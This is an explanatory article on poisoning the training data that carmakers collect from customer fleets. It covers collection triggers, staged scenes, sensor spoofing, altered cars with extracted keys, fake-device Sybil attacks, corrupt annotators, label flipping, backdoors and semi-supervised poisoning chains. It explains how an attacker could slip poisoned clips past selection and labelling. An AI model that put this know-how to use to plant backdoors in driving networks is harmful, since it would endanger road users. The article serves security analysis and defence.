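# Poisoning of fleet-collected training data: how it works, how it is detected, and what contributor privacy costs

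## How recordings from a fleet become training data

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Researchers have studied it since the 2000s, first on spam filters and later on image classifiers and language models. A newer target is fleet data, the recordings and sensor readings that manufacturers gather from many connected devices or vehicles in ordinary use. A contributor is a vehicle or device that supplies such data, together with the person who owns or uses it. Carmakers train driver-assistance software on these data and then install the improved version across the fleet, so someone who can influence the recordings has some influence over other people's cars.

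In Europe, customer cars are a fairly recent source of training data. The Volkswagen companies began using them in Germany before the Europe-wide rollout of January 2026. BayLDA, the Bavarian data protection authority, said at the time that the group had previously relied on specially marked development vehicles. Carmakers want the larger fleet because a few hundred test cars rarely encounter situations such as a deer on a wet road at dusk. BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data from customer fleet* also says that customer cars capture rare situations that test fleets and simulations can hardly reproduce.

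### From the street to the carmaker's servers

A collection trigger is a condition that makes a vehicle save and upload a recording. For example, a BMW iX3 continuously overwrites the footage from its exterior cameras, but keeps it when the driver brakes hard because a cyclist has come out from behind a parked van. BMW Group's *Start der Erhebung von Bilddaten aus BMW Kundenfahrzeugen für kontinuierliche Produktverbesserung* (2026) lists hard braking as a trigger, along with a sudden swerve, an intervention by the emergency braking assistant, and a collision that an assistance system prevents during a motorway lane change. The notice also mentions near misses and obstacles such as lost objects or wild animals.

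For each event, the car saves up to 120 seconds of video, along with radar and ultrasound readings, speed, steering angle, brake pedal position, the time, the weather and light, and the exact GPS position. The driver must have agreed beforehand, in the car's privacy menu or in BMW's app. The car encrypts the clip, sends it to BMW and deletes its copy once the transfer succeeds. BMW started collecting this data in Germany on 1 April 2026 with the iX3 and has since added the i3, X5 and 7 Series. By 7 September, BMW Group (2026) described the collection as covering all EU member states.

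In the same month, BMW changed what the car does to a clip before sending it. Originally, software in the car masked faces and number plates as far as it could. *BMW sammelt künftig Kameraaufnahmen aus Kundenfahrzeugen* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that from mid-September cars may send unaltered video, and BMW uses this raw video for machine learning, according to *BMW*, a Greek news item from Star.gr. BMW now blurs faces and plates later, before an employee plays back a clip, as *BMW Is Using Customer Cars To Make Safety Systems Better* (BMWBlog, 2026) explains. Its servers still delete the vehicle identification number on arrival. The change probably matters a little for poisoning, because a pattern on or right beside a number plate, which masking in the car might have smeared over, can now reach the training set intact.

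A collection trigger picks out interesting scenes and also saves bandwidth, since sending everything would be impractical. In a data sheet for the EU Data Act, BMW estimates that one car produces up to 25 gigabytes of data an hour, with the cameras alone producing 20 to 40 megabits a second. These figures are rough, because the same sheet gives 4 terabytes for eight hours, which is twenty times the hourly figure. At that camera rate, a full 120-second event is 300 to 600 megabytes before any further compression.

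Volkswagen Group's programme works similarly. Škoda's *Volkswagen Group launches initiative for greater road safety* (2026) describes a rollout to around 40 European countries from January 2026, starting with Volkswagen passenger cars, followed by CUPRA, Škoda, Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, Audi and Porsche. The emergency braking assistant, manual full braking and sudden evasive manoeuvres can each trigger a transmission. The cars send camera images, driving data and their sensors' detection results. These results are the car's own interpretation of the scene, and an engineer could use them as draft labels for the images.

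Volkswagen's *Privacyverklaring voor de ontwikkeling van rijsystemen ter verhoging van de algemene verkeersveiligheid* adds sound and location to the list. It also names SEAT, Škoda and CARIAD, the group's software company, as further recipients, so a poisoned clip from one brand's car can end up in another brand's development work. BMW may also pass clips to development partners and, in individual cases, to other manufacturers.

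Tesla distinguishes two kinds of clip, each up to 30 seconds long. After a collision or an airbag deployment, the car automatically sends a safety-event clip with the car's identification number. Fleet learning clips are used for training, and Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* says they help the software recognise things such as lane lines, street signs and traffic light positions. The owner has to turn on sharing of these clips at the touchscreen, and Tesla promises not to link them to the owner or the car. BMW and Volkswagen publish examples of what triggers collection, but Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* mentions only "limited scenarios". The disclosure gives the size of a clip as several megabytes, far less than the BMW figures would suggest, and warns that weak connectivity, low battery power or the sampling interval can leave out part of an event, even when nobody has tampered with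 the clip.

How much an attacker's data stands out will depend partly on how many drivers agree to share theirs. A BMW engineer told carsales in 2022 that nearly 80 per cent of customers had consented to an earlier programme, which sent packets of driving data to Munich when the driver switched the car off, when the engine stopped at idle, or while an electric car was charging. Drivers may be less willing to share video of the street outside their house, so that figure is at best a rough guide to consent in the new programmes.

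Fleets also collect recordings indoors. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gathered pictures from test versions of a robot with a camera and sent them to Scale AI, a company that organises the labelling of training data. In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that contract workers in Venezuela had posted some of these pictures in online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot answered that the pictures came from modified development robots whose users had agreed to share data. The case became known as a privacy scandal, but it also shows how many people can handle a recording after it leaves the device. A worker who can copy a picture out of the system can presumably also mislabel it.

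### Selection, labels and training

Carmakers publish much more about collecting recordings than about the later steps, so this section describes those steps mainly from general machine learning practice.

Engineers select only some of the clips, because ten thousand recordings of the same busy junction improve a network little more than a few hundred do. BMW uses the GPS position to avoid duplicate recordings of the same place and to cover as many different traffic environments as possible. The clip of the cyclist behind the van has a good chance of being kept if few other cars have recorded anything similar nearby.

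The clip then needs labels. A label is the right answer for a piece of data, in this case a box around the cyclist in each frame and the word "cyclist". People can draw the boxes by hand, which is slow and expensive. In auto-labelling, another model or some other software labels the data, and people check some of the labels or none. BMW writes that its servers assign people in the images to the general category "person", which sounds like auto-labelling, although the company does not explain how the result enters training. Sometimes the driver supplies the label. To train a network to steer and brake, engineers can use what the driver did next as the right answer for the frame before it, so the contributor provides both the data and its label.

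A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It might take in the pixels of a camera image and output a probability for each kind of object, such as 0.7 for cyclist, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for post. Training finds the parameters by repeated correction, without anyone writing rules for recognising cyclists. These corrections depend on a loss function, which measures how wrong the network currently is.

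For classification a common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled answer. If the label is "cyclist" and the network gave that answer 0.7, the loss is about 0.36. Had the network given it only 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30. Training tries to make the average loss small over all N samples:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

In this formula x_i is a recording, y_i its label, θ stands for all the parameters together, f_θ(x_i) is the output of the network and ℓ is the loss on one sample. An algorithm works out in which direction each parameter has to move for the loss to fall, and moves them all by a small step:

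θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

η is the step size and ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss. In practice, the algorithm estimates the slope from a small batch of samples, takes a step, and repeats this with the next batch, many thousands of times.

The formula does not depend on where a sample came from or whether its label is true. If someone has labelled the cyclist "post", the loss on that clip is lowest when the network also calls the cyclist a post, and training pushes the parameters in that direction. A single such clip among millions will usually have little effect on the average. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of a few dozen or a few thousand.

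Manufacturers usually fine-tune a network that already works, which means they continue to train it on a smaller, newer set of data, such as several thousand clips of cyclists who appear from behind parked vehicles. Fine-tuning takes less computation than training from random parameters, and it gives each clip more weight than it would have in the full collection.

After training, engineers test the network on recordings they kept out of the training set. If the results are good enough, the manufacturer sends the new software to customers' cars over the air. BMW and Volkswagen Group present such updates as the benefit customers get in return for their data.

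The update can also change which scenes the fleet records next, because the emergency braking assistant relies on object detection and its interventions trigger collection. If the new network overlooks a certain kind of object, the assistant will not brake for it, and the manufacturer may receive no clip of the failure unless the driver brakes or swerves.

### What counts as poisoning

Putting tape on a stop sign so that passing cars misclassify it is an attack on a trained model at run time. The error disappears when someone removes the tape, because the network's parameters never changed. Poisoning changes the parameters during training, so every car that installs the software has the error until the manufacturer retrains or replaces the network. The same tape can also poison the network if a passing car records the sign and the manufacturer trains on the clip.

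Accidental faults also put wrong data into the collection. Lenses get dirty, a workshop refits a camera at a slight angle, or a tired annotator clicks on the wrong category. These errors can damage a model too, but most of them point in different directions and partly cancel out when averaged. An attacker picks samples that all push the model in the same direction and tries to make each one look ordinary. Poisoning differs from a fault in intent, which an engineer cannot see in a video. A batch of cameras with a shared defect can produce errors as consistent as an attack, and a clever attacker would want poisoned clips to pass as the result of a defect.

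An attacker's crudest goal is to make the network worse at everything. If a large number of clips are added in which pedestrians are labeled "no object", the next braking assistant will miss more people and may also brake for shadows. Such general degradation usually takes a lot of poisoned data, and the manufacturer's own tests should reveal it because accuracy on the held-out recordings falls.

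Errors on chosen inputs are harder to notice. For example, an attacker might want the network to fail to detect one company's delivery vans but detect every other vehicle as before. Average accuracy hardly changes, because these vans make up a tiny part of any test set. The attacker need not do anything on the day of the accident, because the vans' usual colours are enough to cause the error.

A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen cue, the backdoor trigger, is present. This lets the attacker control when it happens. (A backdoor trigger is unrelated to a collection trigger, which only makes a car save a clip.) For example, an attacker could add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data and label them "speed limit 80". The trained network still classifies clean stop signs correctly, so it passes its tests. Months later,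 somebody puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign at a junction of their choosing, and cars with the new software mistake it for a speed limit sign.

All of these examples depend on wrong labels, and a second annotator could catch a stop sign labelled "speed limit 80". In clean-label poisoning every label is correct, so checking labels does not reveal the attack. The attacker puts the yellow sticker only on genuine speed-limit signs, which annotators label as speed limits. The network may learn to treat the sticker as evidence for a speed limit, and later misclassify a stop sign that carries it. This simple version is often weak, because the network can recognise a speed-limit sign without the sticker and so may learn little from it. In stronger versions, researchers alter the images slightly to make the sign's usual features less useful for recognising it. Clean-label poisoning can also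 cause errors on chosen inputs without a sticker or other cue.

### How fleet data differ from data scraped off the web

Researchers have tested many poisoning attacks on the kind of image and text collections that companies scrape from the web, where an attacker can publish a picture and wait for a crawler to find it. Fleet data are harder to reach in one respect, because an attacker needs a suitable car for each contributor. Contributing to BMW's collection requires a recent BMW, and posing as twenty contributors requires twenty, unless the attacker finds a way to impersonate cars.

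Once attackers have the car, however, they can work on it in private for as long as they like. They can tamper with its sensors and wiring, choose where it drives, and stage scenes in front of its cameras. The consent menu does not stop them, because they give the consent themselves. Encryption does not help much either, because it protects a clip from strangers on the way to the server, and a staged scene is already in the clip before the car encrypts it.

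The search for rare events also helps the attacker, because it can raise the poison budget as a share of the training data. The poison budget is the amount of training data that the attacker controls, measured as a number of samples, a share of the whole, or a number of vehicles. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a manufacturer has ten million clips of ordinary driving and an attacker contributes twenty staged ones, a share of 0.0002 per cent. If engineers then pick out 2,000 clips of animals on the road at night for fine-tuning, including all twenty staged ones, the attacker's share rises to 1 per cent without any further recording. An attacker can also set off a collection trigger deliberately, for example by braking hard. Selection by location can help or hinder the attacker. Engineers may reduce twenty scenes at one junction to a few when they remove duplicates, but twenty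 scenes in twenty villages offer the variety that BMW is looking for.

Repeated retraining can also help an attacker. Companies scrape the web repeatedly too, but a car owner receives the updated software after each round of training. An attacker can try the new software on the staged scene, see whether it behaves differently, and adjust the next batch of clips. BMW keeps recordings for as long as it needs them for development, so a poisoned clip may enter several training runs after the attacker has sold the car. Only the manufacturer can search its private collection for suspicious clips, whereas outsiders can search a public web dataset. The manufacturer can leave bad clips out each time it retrains, provided that its engineers can tell which clips are bad and which others came from the same car.

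## How false data gets into the collection

Someone who wants false clips in a carmaker's collection can stage scenes on the street, tamper with a car, send data from fake cars, break into a server, or work as an annotator and mislabel clips. Some of these methods affect only a handful of clips, but others could affect the whole collection. They leave traces in different places, so a manufacturer that monitors only its servers will miss most of them.

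### Staged scenes

An attacker can stage a scene with only props and a street where suitable cars pass. For example, somebody could push a dummy cyclist out from behind a parked van as a BMW iX3 approaches, causing the driver to brake hard and the car to upload a clip. Nobody has tampered with the car, and its camera has accurately recorded the scene, so no check on the hardware or the upload would reveal anything wrong.

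This produces few clips, though. If 5,000 cars a day use the street and one in 500 is a participating model whose owner shares video (both numbers are invented), ten cars a day could send a clip, but some of their drivers will not brake. Attackers who drive past the dummy in their own car can repeat the scene as often as they like, but then all the clips come from one contributor. Either way, the clips show the same dummy at the same GPS position within a few days, and neighbours may remember the person who repeatedly pushed a bicycle into the road.

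Researchers have built many props that fool trained networks at run time. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a round mirror that threw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then took for an 80 km/h sign, and posters on the road surface that made camera-based detectors report objects that were not there. The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), a joint study by EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports that researchers made one manufacturer's autopilot brake for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stop for a road sign hidden in a billboard advertisement. A poisoner could also use such props, because a phantom object can set off a collection trigger. In a Volkswagen, a fooled detector could also attach a wrong draft label to the clip.

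### Interference with sensors

An attacker can also falsify what the sensor records without changing the scene. If the car belongs to someone else, the attacker needs equipment near the road. In the GhostStripe attack, which Gupta and Passerone include in their survey, light-emitting diodes produce stripes in the camera image that people at the roadside cannot see, causing the car to misclassify the traffic sign. Attackers can also interfere with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The NIS Cooperation Group cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers 110 metres away fed false LiDAR readings to a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. BMW does not list LiDAR among the data in its clips, so this attack matters mainly to other manufacturers.

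Attackers who own a car in the fleet can use much simpler methods, such as putting a film over the lens or turning the camera mount by a degree or two. Every clip the car uploads then has the same distortion. They might also falsify the GPS position so that deduplication doesn't remove repeated recordings of one staged scene, although an engineer could still notice that the recordings all have the same background.

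Disagreement between sensors is the most useful trace of false data. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. But an attacker can plan for this check. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which places false LiDAR points where they agree with the camera image. Its inventors tested it on three LiDAR-only systems and five models that combine camera and LiDAR. Ordinary faults also cause disagreements, and a film placed over the lens could be mistaken for such a fault.

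### Altered cars

Someone who controls a car's computer can replace the recording before the car encrypts and sends it. Researchers at TU Berlin have shown that an outsider can gain such control over a Tesla. The announcement of their December 2023 talk, the Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, describes root access (full administrator rights) to the Autopilot computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance. The researchers could extract program code and user data, and they obtained a cryptographic key, unique to that computer, that Autopilot uses to prove its identity to Tesla's servers.

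A determined attacker could afford the tools, which cost 600 euros according to Notebookcheck, although the work also took time and specialised knowledge. An earlier attack on Tesla's infotainment computer, which runs the screen and the entertainment functions, also yielded a key that authenticates the car over Tesla's network. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* noted that the attacker needed physical access to the vehicle, which an owner already has.

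In a later talk, *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues reported that largely the same attack worked on the newer Autopilot computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023, and that they had encountered no new protections. They listed the key for Tesla's cloud and the key that encrypts the neural network's weights among the secrets that could be extracted. Two deeper keys in the chip seemed to be safe.

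The Berlin group wanted to help with accident investigations and privacy research, and its slides do not describe any attempt to send Tesla a forged clip, so it is not known whether Tesla would accept one. Someone with the key could presumably connect to the server as a genuine car, and a digital signature made with that key would not expose the forgery. An attacker with the current network's weights can also test poisoned clips on a copy of the network and upload only the ones that work, without waiting for the next update to see their effect.

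One altered car still counts as one contributor. It can plausibly report a few emergency stops a month, but a car that reports forty a day will attract attention. The manufacturer cannot see the physical traces of the alteration, because they are on a circuit board in the attacker's garage.

An attacker who could take over other people's cars remotely would not have this limit. The NIS Cooperation Group recounts that in 2015 researchers gained remote access to a car's systems and could affect its steering and braking, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2023, another team reached a car's internal networks through its Bluetooth connection. These researchers were interested in driving functions rather than recordings. If a similar flaw gave access to the cameras of a few thousand cars, the false clips would come from real cars with different owners, in different towns and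 with ordinary histories. They would be much harder to notice than false clips from one busy car, but the attack would require a flaw that works across the fleet and stays unrepaired long enough to use.

### Invented devices

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many contributors. The best-documented case involving road traffic concerns Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones and lets them report accidents and police checks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Ghost Riders* how they added many simulated vehicles to Waze.

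The researchers first tested a single simulated phone on empty roads, mostly in the small hours, and stopped a test if a real user came near. One fake vehicle moving slowly was enough to create a traffic jam on the map, on highways, local roads and residential streets in five US states and British Columbia. The jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by. The phone could also report accidents or road closures anywhere. Each report stayed on the map for about half an hour unless two users in a row marked it as "not there". Google Maps also showed the false accidents, but not the false jams.

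On a busier road, the fake vehicles have to outvote real ones. By mixing slow and fast fake cars, Wang and colleagues inferred how Waze combined conflicting speeds:

S = (S_major · n_major + S_avg · n_minor) / (n_major + n_minor)

Here n_major and n_minor are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S_major is the speed of the larger group, and S_avg is the ordinary average speed of all the cars. With three fake cars at 10 miles an hour and two real ones at 65, the ordinary average is 32 and the formula gives 18.8. Both are below 40, the speed under which Waze marked a highway as congested. The formula gives the majority more weight, which protects the map against one phone with a faulty GPS receiver. But when the attacker's fake cars are the majority, it makes the false jam look worse than the ordinary average would.

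The researchers needed few resources to make fake vehicles the majority. A laptop could simulate only ten complete phones, so they wrote small programs that imitated the app's messages. One ordinary server ran 1,000 of these fake vehicles with 2 per cent of its processor and 11 per cent of its memory, and a script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. The 1,000 vehicles simulated driving at 15 miles an hour on a secluded highway in Texas and kept a false jam on the map for an hour. They all used the same internet address, which was an obvious trace, but the researchers had no problems during the test.

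The same programs could also track real users, which alarmed the public more than the false jams did. Waze said it had added safeguards against the tracking and knew of no such attack on unwitting users (Sophos, 2016). Wang and colleagues also point to Uber drivers who generated fake rides to collect bonuses.

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, produced a similar effect with real phones. His *Google Maps Hacks* (2020) describes pulling 99 smartphones through the streets in a handcart, which turned a green street red on Google Maps. The false jam appeared about an hour later, according to Deseret News. Android Authority reported that he needed more than a year to gather enough phones for a single day of use, mostly by borrowing and renting them. A check for genuine devices would not have caught him, because every phone was genuine and reported its true location. Google was wrong only in assuming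 that each slow phone belonged to somebody in a car.

In both cases, false reports corrupted a live service. The red lines disappeared when the reports stopped, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Weckert tested whether the reports affected any network that Google trained later. Both cases do show how easily an attacker can add extra contributors when a service accepts anyone with an app. Wang and colleagues concluded that attackers could get around checks on email addresses, phone numbers and device serial numbers. Simulating a nonexistent BMW is harder, since the server presumably expects credentials from a real car's hardware. Dashcam apps, phone-based mapping and other services without special hardware are closer to Waze.

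### The carmaker's own servers

An intruder with write access to the storage system could add clips, replace existing ones or change their labels without needing a car, and could do this across the whole collection. The tampering would leave traces in access logs and in differences between stored clips and older backups, provided that the manufacturer keeps the logs and backups where the intruder cannot change them.

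*Connected and Exposed* (2025) recounts how, in 2022, security researchers reached internal systems of several carmakers through poorly protected interfaces and retrieved location histories and personal data from thousands of vehicles. The NIS Cooperation Group cites work from the same year in which researchers could manipulate vehicle controls through the cloud systems of many manufacturers. These intrusions were into customer and vehicle services. A training archive may sit on a separate network with fewer connections to the internet, and being able to read a customer's location does not give an intruder permission to change training clips.

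Counts of software flaws give a rough idea of how much there is to defend. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (2025) reports that Basu and Staron identified 1,663 automotive vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), a seven-year analysis from Gothenburg, notes that car software now includes web and phone applications, cloud services and simulation as well as the programs on chips in the car. Many of the vulnerabilities counted are unrelated to camera recordings, so the total cannot be converted into a probability of poisoning.

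The attacker could also be a company with legitimate access, or a government that pressures one. The NIS Cooperation Group lists 107 risks to connected cars and ranks 14 as top risks. One of the 14 is that a hostile country changes a driving system "at the training phase" so that it behaves dangerously in specific situations abroad. A supplier that trains the network already controls the training data, since it chooses the clips and labels itself. The group considers this risk very complex to assess. It argues that manufacturers normally want their systems to work, but that some suppliers may be open to coercion.

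### Labels changed by annotators

An annotator can poison a clip by labelling it falsely, without altering the footage. An attacker therefore needs an account in the labelling software, or enough money to bribe someone who has one. Contract workers in Venezuela handled iRobot's pictures. Tesla also once relied on an outside firm for labelling, then built its own team of more than 1,000 people. CleanTechnica reported from the company's AI Day event that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, attributed the change to slow, low-quality work, so better security was at most a side effect.

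The simplest attack is label flipping, which replaces correct labels with wrong ones. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes random flips, which lower accuracy everywhere, from flips aimed at one category. In one experiment it reviews, carefully chosen flips multiplied the error rate by 6.0 on handwritten digits, by 4.5 on spam email and by 2.8 on breast cancer data. The attacker had complete knowledge of the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, and the task had only two categories. The paper adds that attackers in such studies typically control less than 30 per cent of the samples, a limit far above what one annotator could reach.

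If 1,000 annotators share the work equally, each supplies 0.1 per cent of the labels. If one of them flipped labels at random, the errors would be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. That annotator could do more harm by mislabelling only the clips that show one company's delivery vans, because a few hundred wrong labels may be a large part of the network's training data on those vans. The labelling software presumably records who set each label, so the wrong labels could be traced to the annotator. Having a second annotator label the same clips independently would reveal the pattern, but would roughly double the cost of labelling.

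### Known incidents

The public evidence collected by European authorities includes no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a carmaker's training set. In January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group wrote that nobody had recorded an attack directly on the AI systems in cars. That statement does not directly cover training archives, which are kept outside the car. But in its analysis of tampering during training, the group cites demonstrations by researchers and no actual case.

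The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety. The group warns that such an attack would be hard to prove and attribute because the systems are so complex. A manufacturer that discovered twenty strange clips could delete them, retrain and tell nobody, and it might never know whether it had removed an attack or the output of a broken camera. The documented incidents are false vehicles in live maps, extracted keys and leaked customer data. Most were the work of researchers who published what they did. The incidents show that outsiders can reach several of the entry points, but not that anyone has used one to poison a driving network.

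### Getting past selection

A false recording has no effect until it reaches the training set, and most recordings never get that far. The expected number of poisoned clips in training is roughly

k = n · p_trigger · p_upload · p_select

where n is the number of staged encounters and the three probabilities are the chances that an encounter sets off a collection trigger, that the resulting clip arrives, and that engineers choose it. Suppose an attacker stages 100 encounters, half of them fire a trigger and 80 per cent of those clips arrive. If engineers keep one clip in ten, four poisoned clips enter training. If they are looking for exactly this kind of event and keep six in ten, 24 do.

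Attackers using their own car can raise the first probability almost to one if they know which events trigger collection. BMW has published examples of these events, but Tesla drivers have to guess. Privacy law pushes manufacturers to tell customers what they collect, which also helps attackers plan.

Selection on the server may depend on the network itself. In active learning, the current network processes unlabelled clips and engineers send those it is least certain about to the annotators. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the output probabilities:

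H = − Σ p_j · ln p_j

If a network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to cyclist, 0.2 to pedestrian and 0.1 to post, its prediction has an entropy of 0.80. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three categories. An attacker can try to produce such an uncertain prediction by staging an object that looks half like a cyclist and half like a post. If only the most uncertain clips are labeled, the clip of that object will probably be among them. An attacker with a copy of the network could measure the entropy of each scene before recording it.

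An attacker with many contributors can also use up the limited labelling budget on worthless clips. If annotators can handle 2,000 clips a week and 300 strange but worthless ones rank at the top, 300 genuine rare events go unlabelled. The network learns nothing false this way, but it does not learn from the events that were missed, such as a deer on a wet road.

Carmakers do not publish their selection rules, so it is uncertain how well either approach would work on a real fleet. A rule that selects surprising clips also brings the staged clip to an annotator or engineer sooner than random sampling would. That person may label the half-cyclist and move on, or may wonder why five cars encountered the same odd object in one week.

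### When the driver supplies the label

If engineers use drivers' actions as training labels, attackers can control those labels by how they drive. For example, an attacker who wants cars to brake for harmless blue bins can place some at the roadside and brake hard at each one. A second annotator would find nothing to correct, because the image is real and the driver did brake.

Spam filters had the same weakness long before cars did. Ramirez and colleagues describe an attack in which the sender uses a blacklisted address to send messages that resemble ordinary mail. The system labels the messages as spam because of the address, and the filter then trains on ordinary words labeled "spam". The attacker needs to know the rule that assigns the labels but doesn't have to change any labels directly.

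Given the published collection triggers, an attacker with one car may find it easier to teach a network to brake needlessly than to ignore a stop sign. Braking for a blue bin is itself a trigger, so each repetition produces a clip. Driving through a stop sign without slowing down produces one only if it leads to a near miss or an intervention by the car. But the manufacturer can discover needless braking more easily, because customers complain about it.

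One driver can produce only as much false data as one person plausibly could in a month, though friends could add more. Comparing the data with other drivers' would reveal the false braking, because hundreds of cars pass similar bins without braking. If the object is rare, there may be no data from other drivers to compare.

### When a model supplies the label

According to CleanTechnica, Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, said at the company's AI Day that it had turned to auto-labelling because even a large team of people could not label enough training data for its networks. Clips from customers' cars and engineering cars go to servers, where neural networks produce intermediate results and another algorithm turns them into labels. A clip that causes errors in those networks gets a wrong label even without a corrupt annotator.

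*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed how much an attacker can influence a system that labels its own data. Semi-supervised learning uses a small set of labelled examples and a much larger unlabelled set. The network predicts a label for each unlabelled image, and once its confidence is high enough, training treats the prediction as correct. One of the methods Carlini attacked requires 95 per cent confidence.

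Suppose the attacker wants one particular photograph of a stop sign, x*, to come out as "speed limit". Uploading the photograph alone does not work, because the network will probably recognise the stop sign and guess correctly. So the attacker also takes a speed-limit picture from the labelled set, x′, and blends the two in many small steps:

x(α) = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x*

This goes from the speed-limit picture at α = 0 to the stop sign at α = 1. The attacker uploads the whole series without labels. The network soon learns to classify the first picture as a speed limit, and it predicts the same for the second because the two are almost identical. Training reinforces that prediction, so the network classifies the third picture as a speed limit too, and this continues along the series until it mislabels the stop sign itself. Carlini tested eleven ways of spacing the pictures and found it most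 effective to put about three times as many near the labelled speed-limit picture as near the stop sign.

Carlini tested three datasets and seven learning methods, and found that poisoning 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled images was enough to give chosen test images any label the attacker wanted. Clean-label attacks on fully labelled data required about 1 per cent to do the same. The more accurate learning methods were also easier to poison. That makes sense, because their accuracy comes from spreading labels from a few known examples to similar unknown ones, and the chain of poisoned images uses the same process. A manufacturer therefore cannot expect better training methods to solve the problem.

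In a collection of a million unlabelled clips, 0.1 per cent is 1,000 clips, far more than a person staging scenes with a dummy and a parked van is likely to contribute. In a fine-tuning set of 20,000, it is 20. The attack's requirements are also easier to meet on the web than on the road. Carlini's attacker knows part of the labelled data and can upload any image, but blended images, such as a sign that is 40 per cent stop sign and 60 per cent speed limit, do not occur on real streets. Somebody with an altered car could perhaps insert blended frames, but an attacker staging scenes would have to paint a series of intermediate signs and hope that the network treats each one as similar enough to the last.

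Tesla's arrangement also differs from the one Carlini attacked. If a separate, fixed set of networks labels the clips, a chain of clips cannot change those networks' guesses during training. It could affect later guesses only if engineers retrained the labelling networks on clips those networks had labelled earlier. Tesla has not said publicly whether or how often it does this.

Carlini points out that having people review all the unlabelled data would defeat the purpose of leaving it unlabelled. Reviewing a sample is practical but catches little when few clips are poisoned. If annotators look at a random 1 per cent of the clips, they have about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing at least one of twenty poisoned clips. They would also have to recognise it as poisoned, and in a chain like Carlini's, the pictures near the labelled end have labels that look correct.

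## How poisoned samples change a trained network

Once a poisoned clip passes selection and labelling, the network trains on it like any other sample. Its effect depends on how the attacker chose it and, less obviously, on what the unpoisoned clips in the training set show.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Researchers usually write poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, give the general form. For an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, it amounts to this:

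minimise over D_p: ℓ( f_θ*(x_t), y_adv )

where θ* = arg min over θ of L(θ; D ∪ D_p)

D is the honest training data, D_p is the set of poisoned samples, and D ∪ D_p is their union. L is the average training loss, as before, and "arg min" means the parameters that make it smallest, so θ* is the trained network. The target x_t is the input the attacker wants misread, such as a photograph of one particular stop sign, and y_adv is the answer the attacker wants for it, such as "speed limit 80". The first line is the attacker's aim, measured on the trained network, which the attacker can influence only by changing D_p. The second line is ordinary training, which the developer carries out in good faith.

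Other aims change only the first line. To make the network worse at everything, an attacker maximises the network's average loss on clean validation data. To plant a backdoor, the attacker minimises the average loss over many inputs that carry the trigger, all labelled y_adv.

Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network. To score one candidate set of poisoned clips, the attacker would have to train the network to the end, check its output for x_t, change one clip slightly and train again. The attacker could instead use calculus to work out how θ* would move if one pixel in a poisoned clip changed. But that calculation needs the inverse of a matrix containing every second derivative of the training loss. For a network with ten million parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁴ entries, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Software can approximate the inverse's effect without storing the matrix,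 but the calculation assumes that training ends in one well-defined minimum. Deep networks have many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the batches. An attacker outside the organization also doesn't know D.

Attackers therefore use approximate methods that need less computation. Some attackers follow a simple rule, and others simulate part of the training on their own network. MetaPoison, one of the methods that Zhao and colleagues review, succeeded against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains networks for its customers.

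### Label flipping and backdoors

Label flipping is the simplest poisoning rule and requires no knowledge of the network. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which deep networks reached zero training error on data with completely random labels, then failed on test data. Weight decay and dropout, two common precautions against overfitting, did not prevent this. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a low training loss whether the labels are correct.

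An attacker can also choose which labels to flip. In an attack called FLIP, researchers corrupted 2 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and obtained an almost perfect backdoor without altering any images. A dishonest annotator could therefore plant a backdoor without access to a car or a camera, although choosing the right labels takes computation that random flipping does not.

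The usual way to plant a backdoor is to put a sticker in some training images and give those images a false label, a method that comes from BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues. The sticker perfectly predicts the false label during training, so the network learns to rely on it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues note in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) that the attacker needs virtually no knowledge of the model, which only has to be flexible enough to learn the backdoor alongside its normal task.

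The attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026) likewise knows nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure, but has the clean training set and uses it to choose which images to alter. Carmakers don't release their training sets, so someone poisoning fleet data would have to choose scenes with less information.

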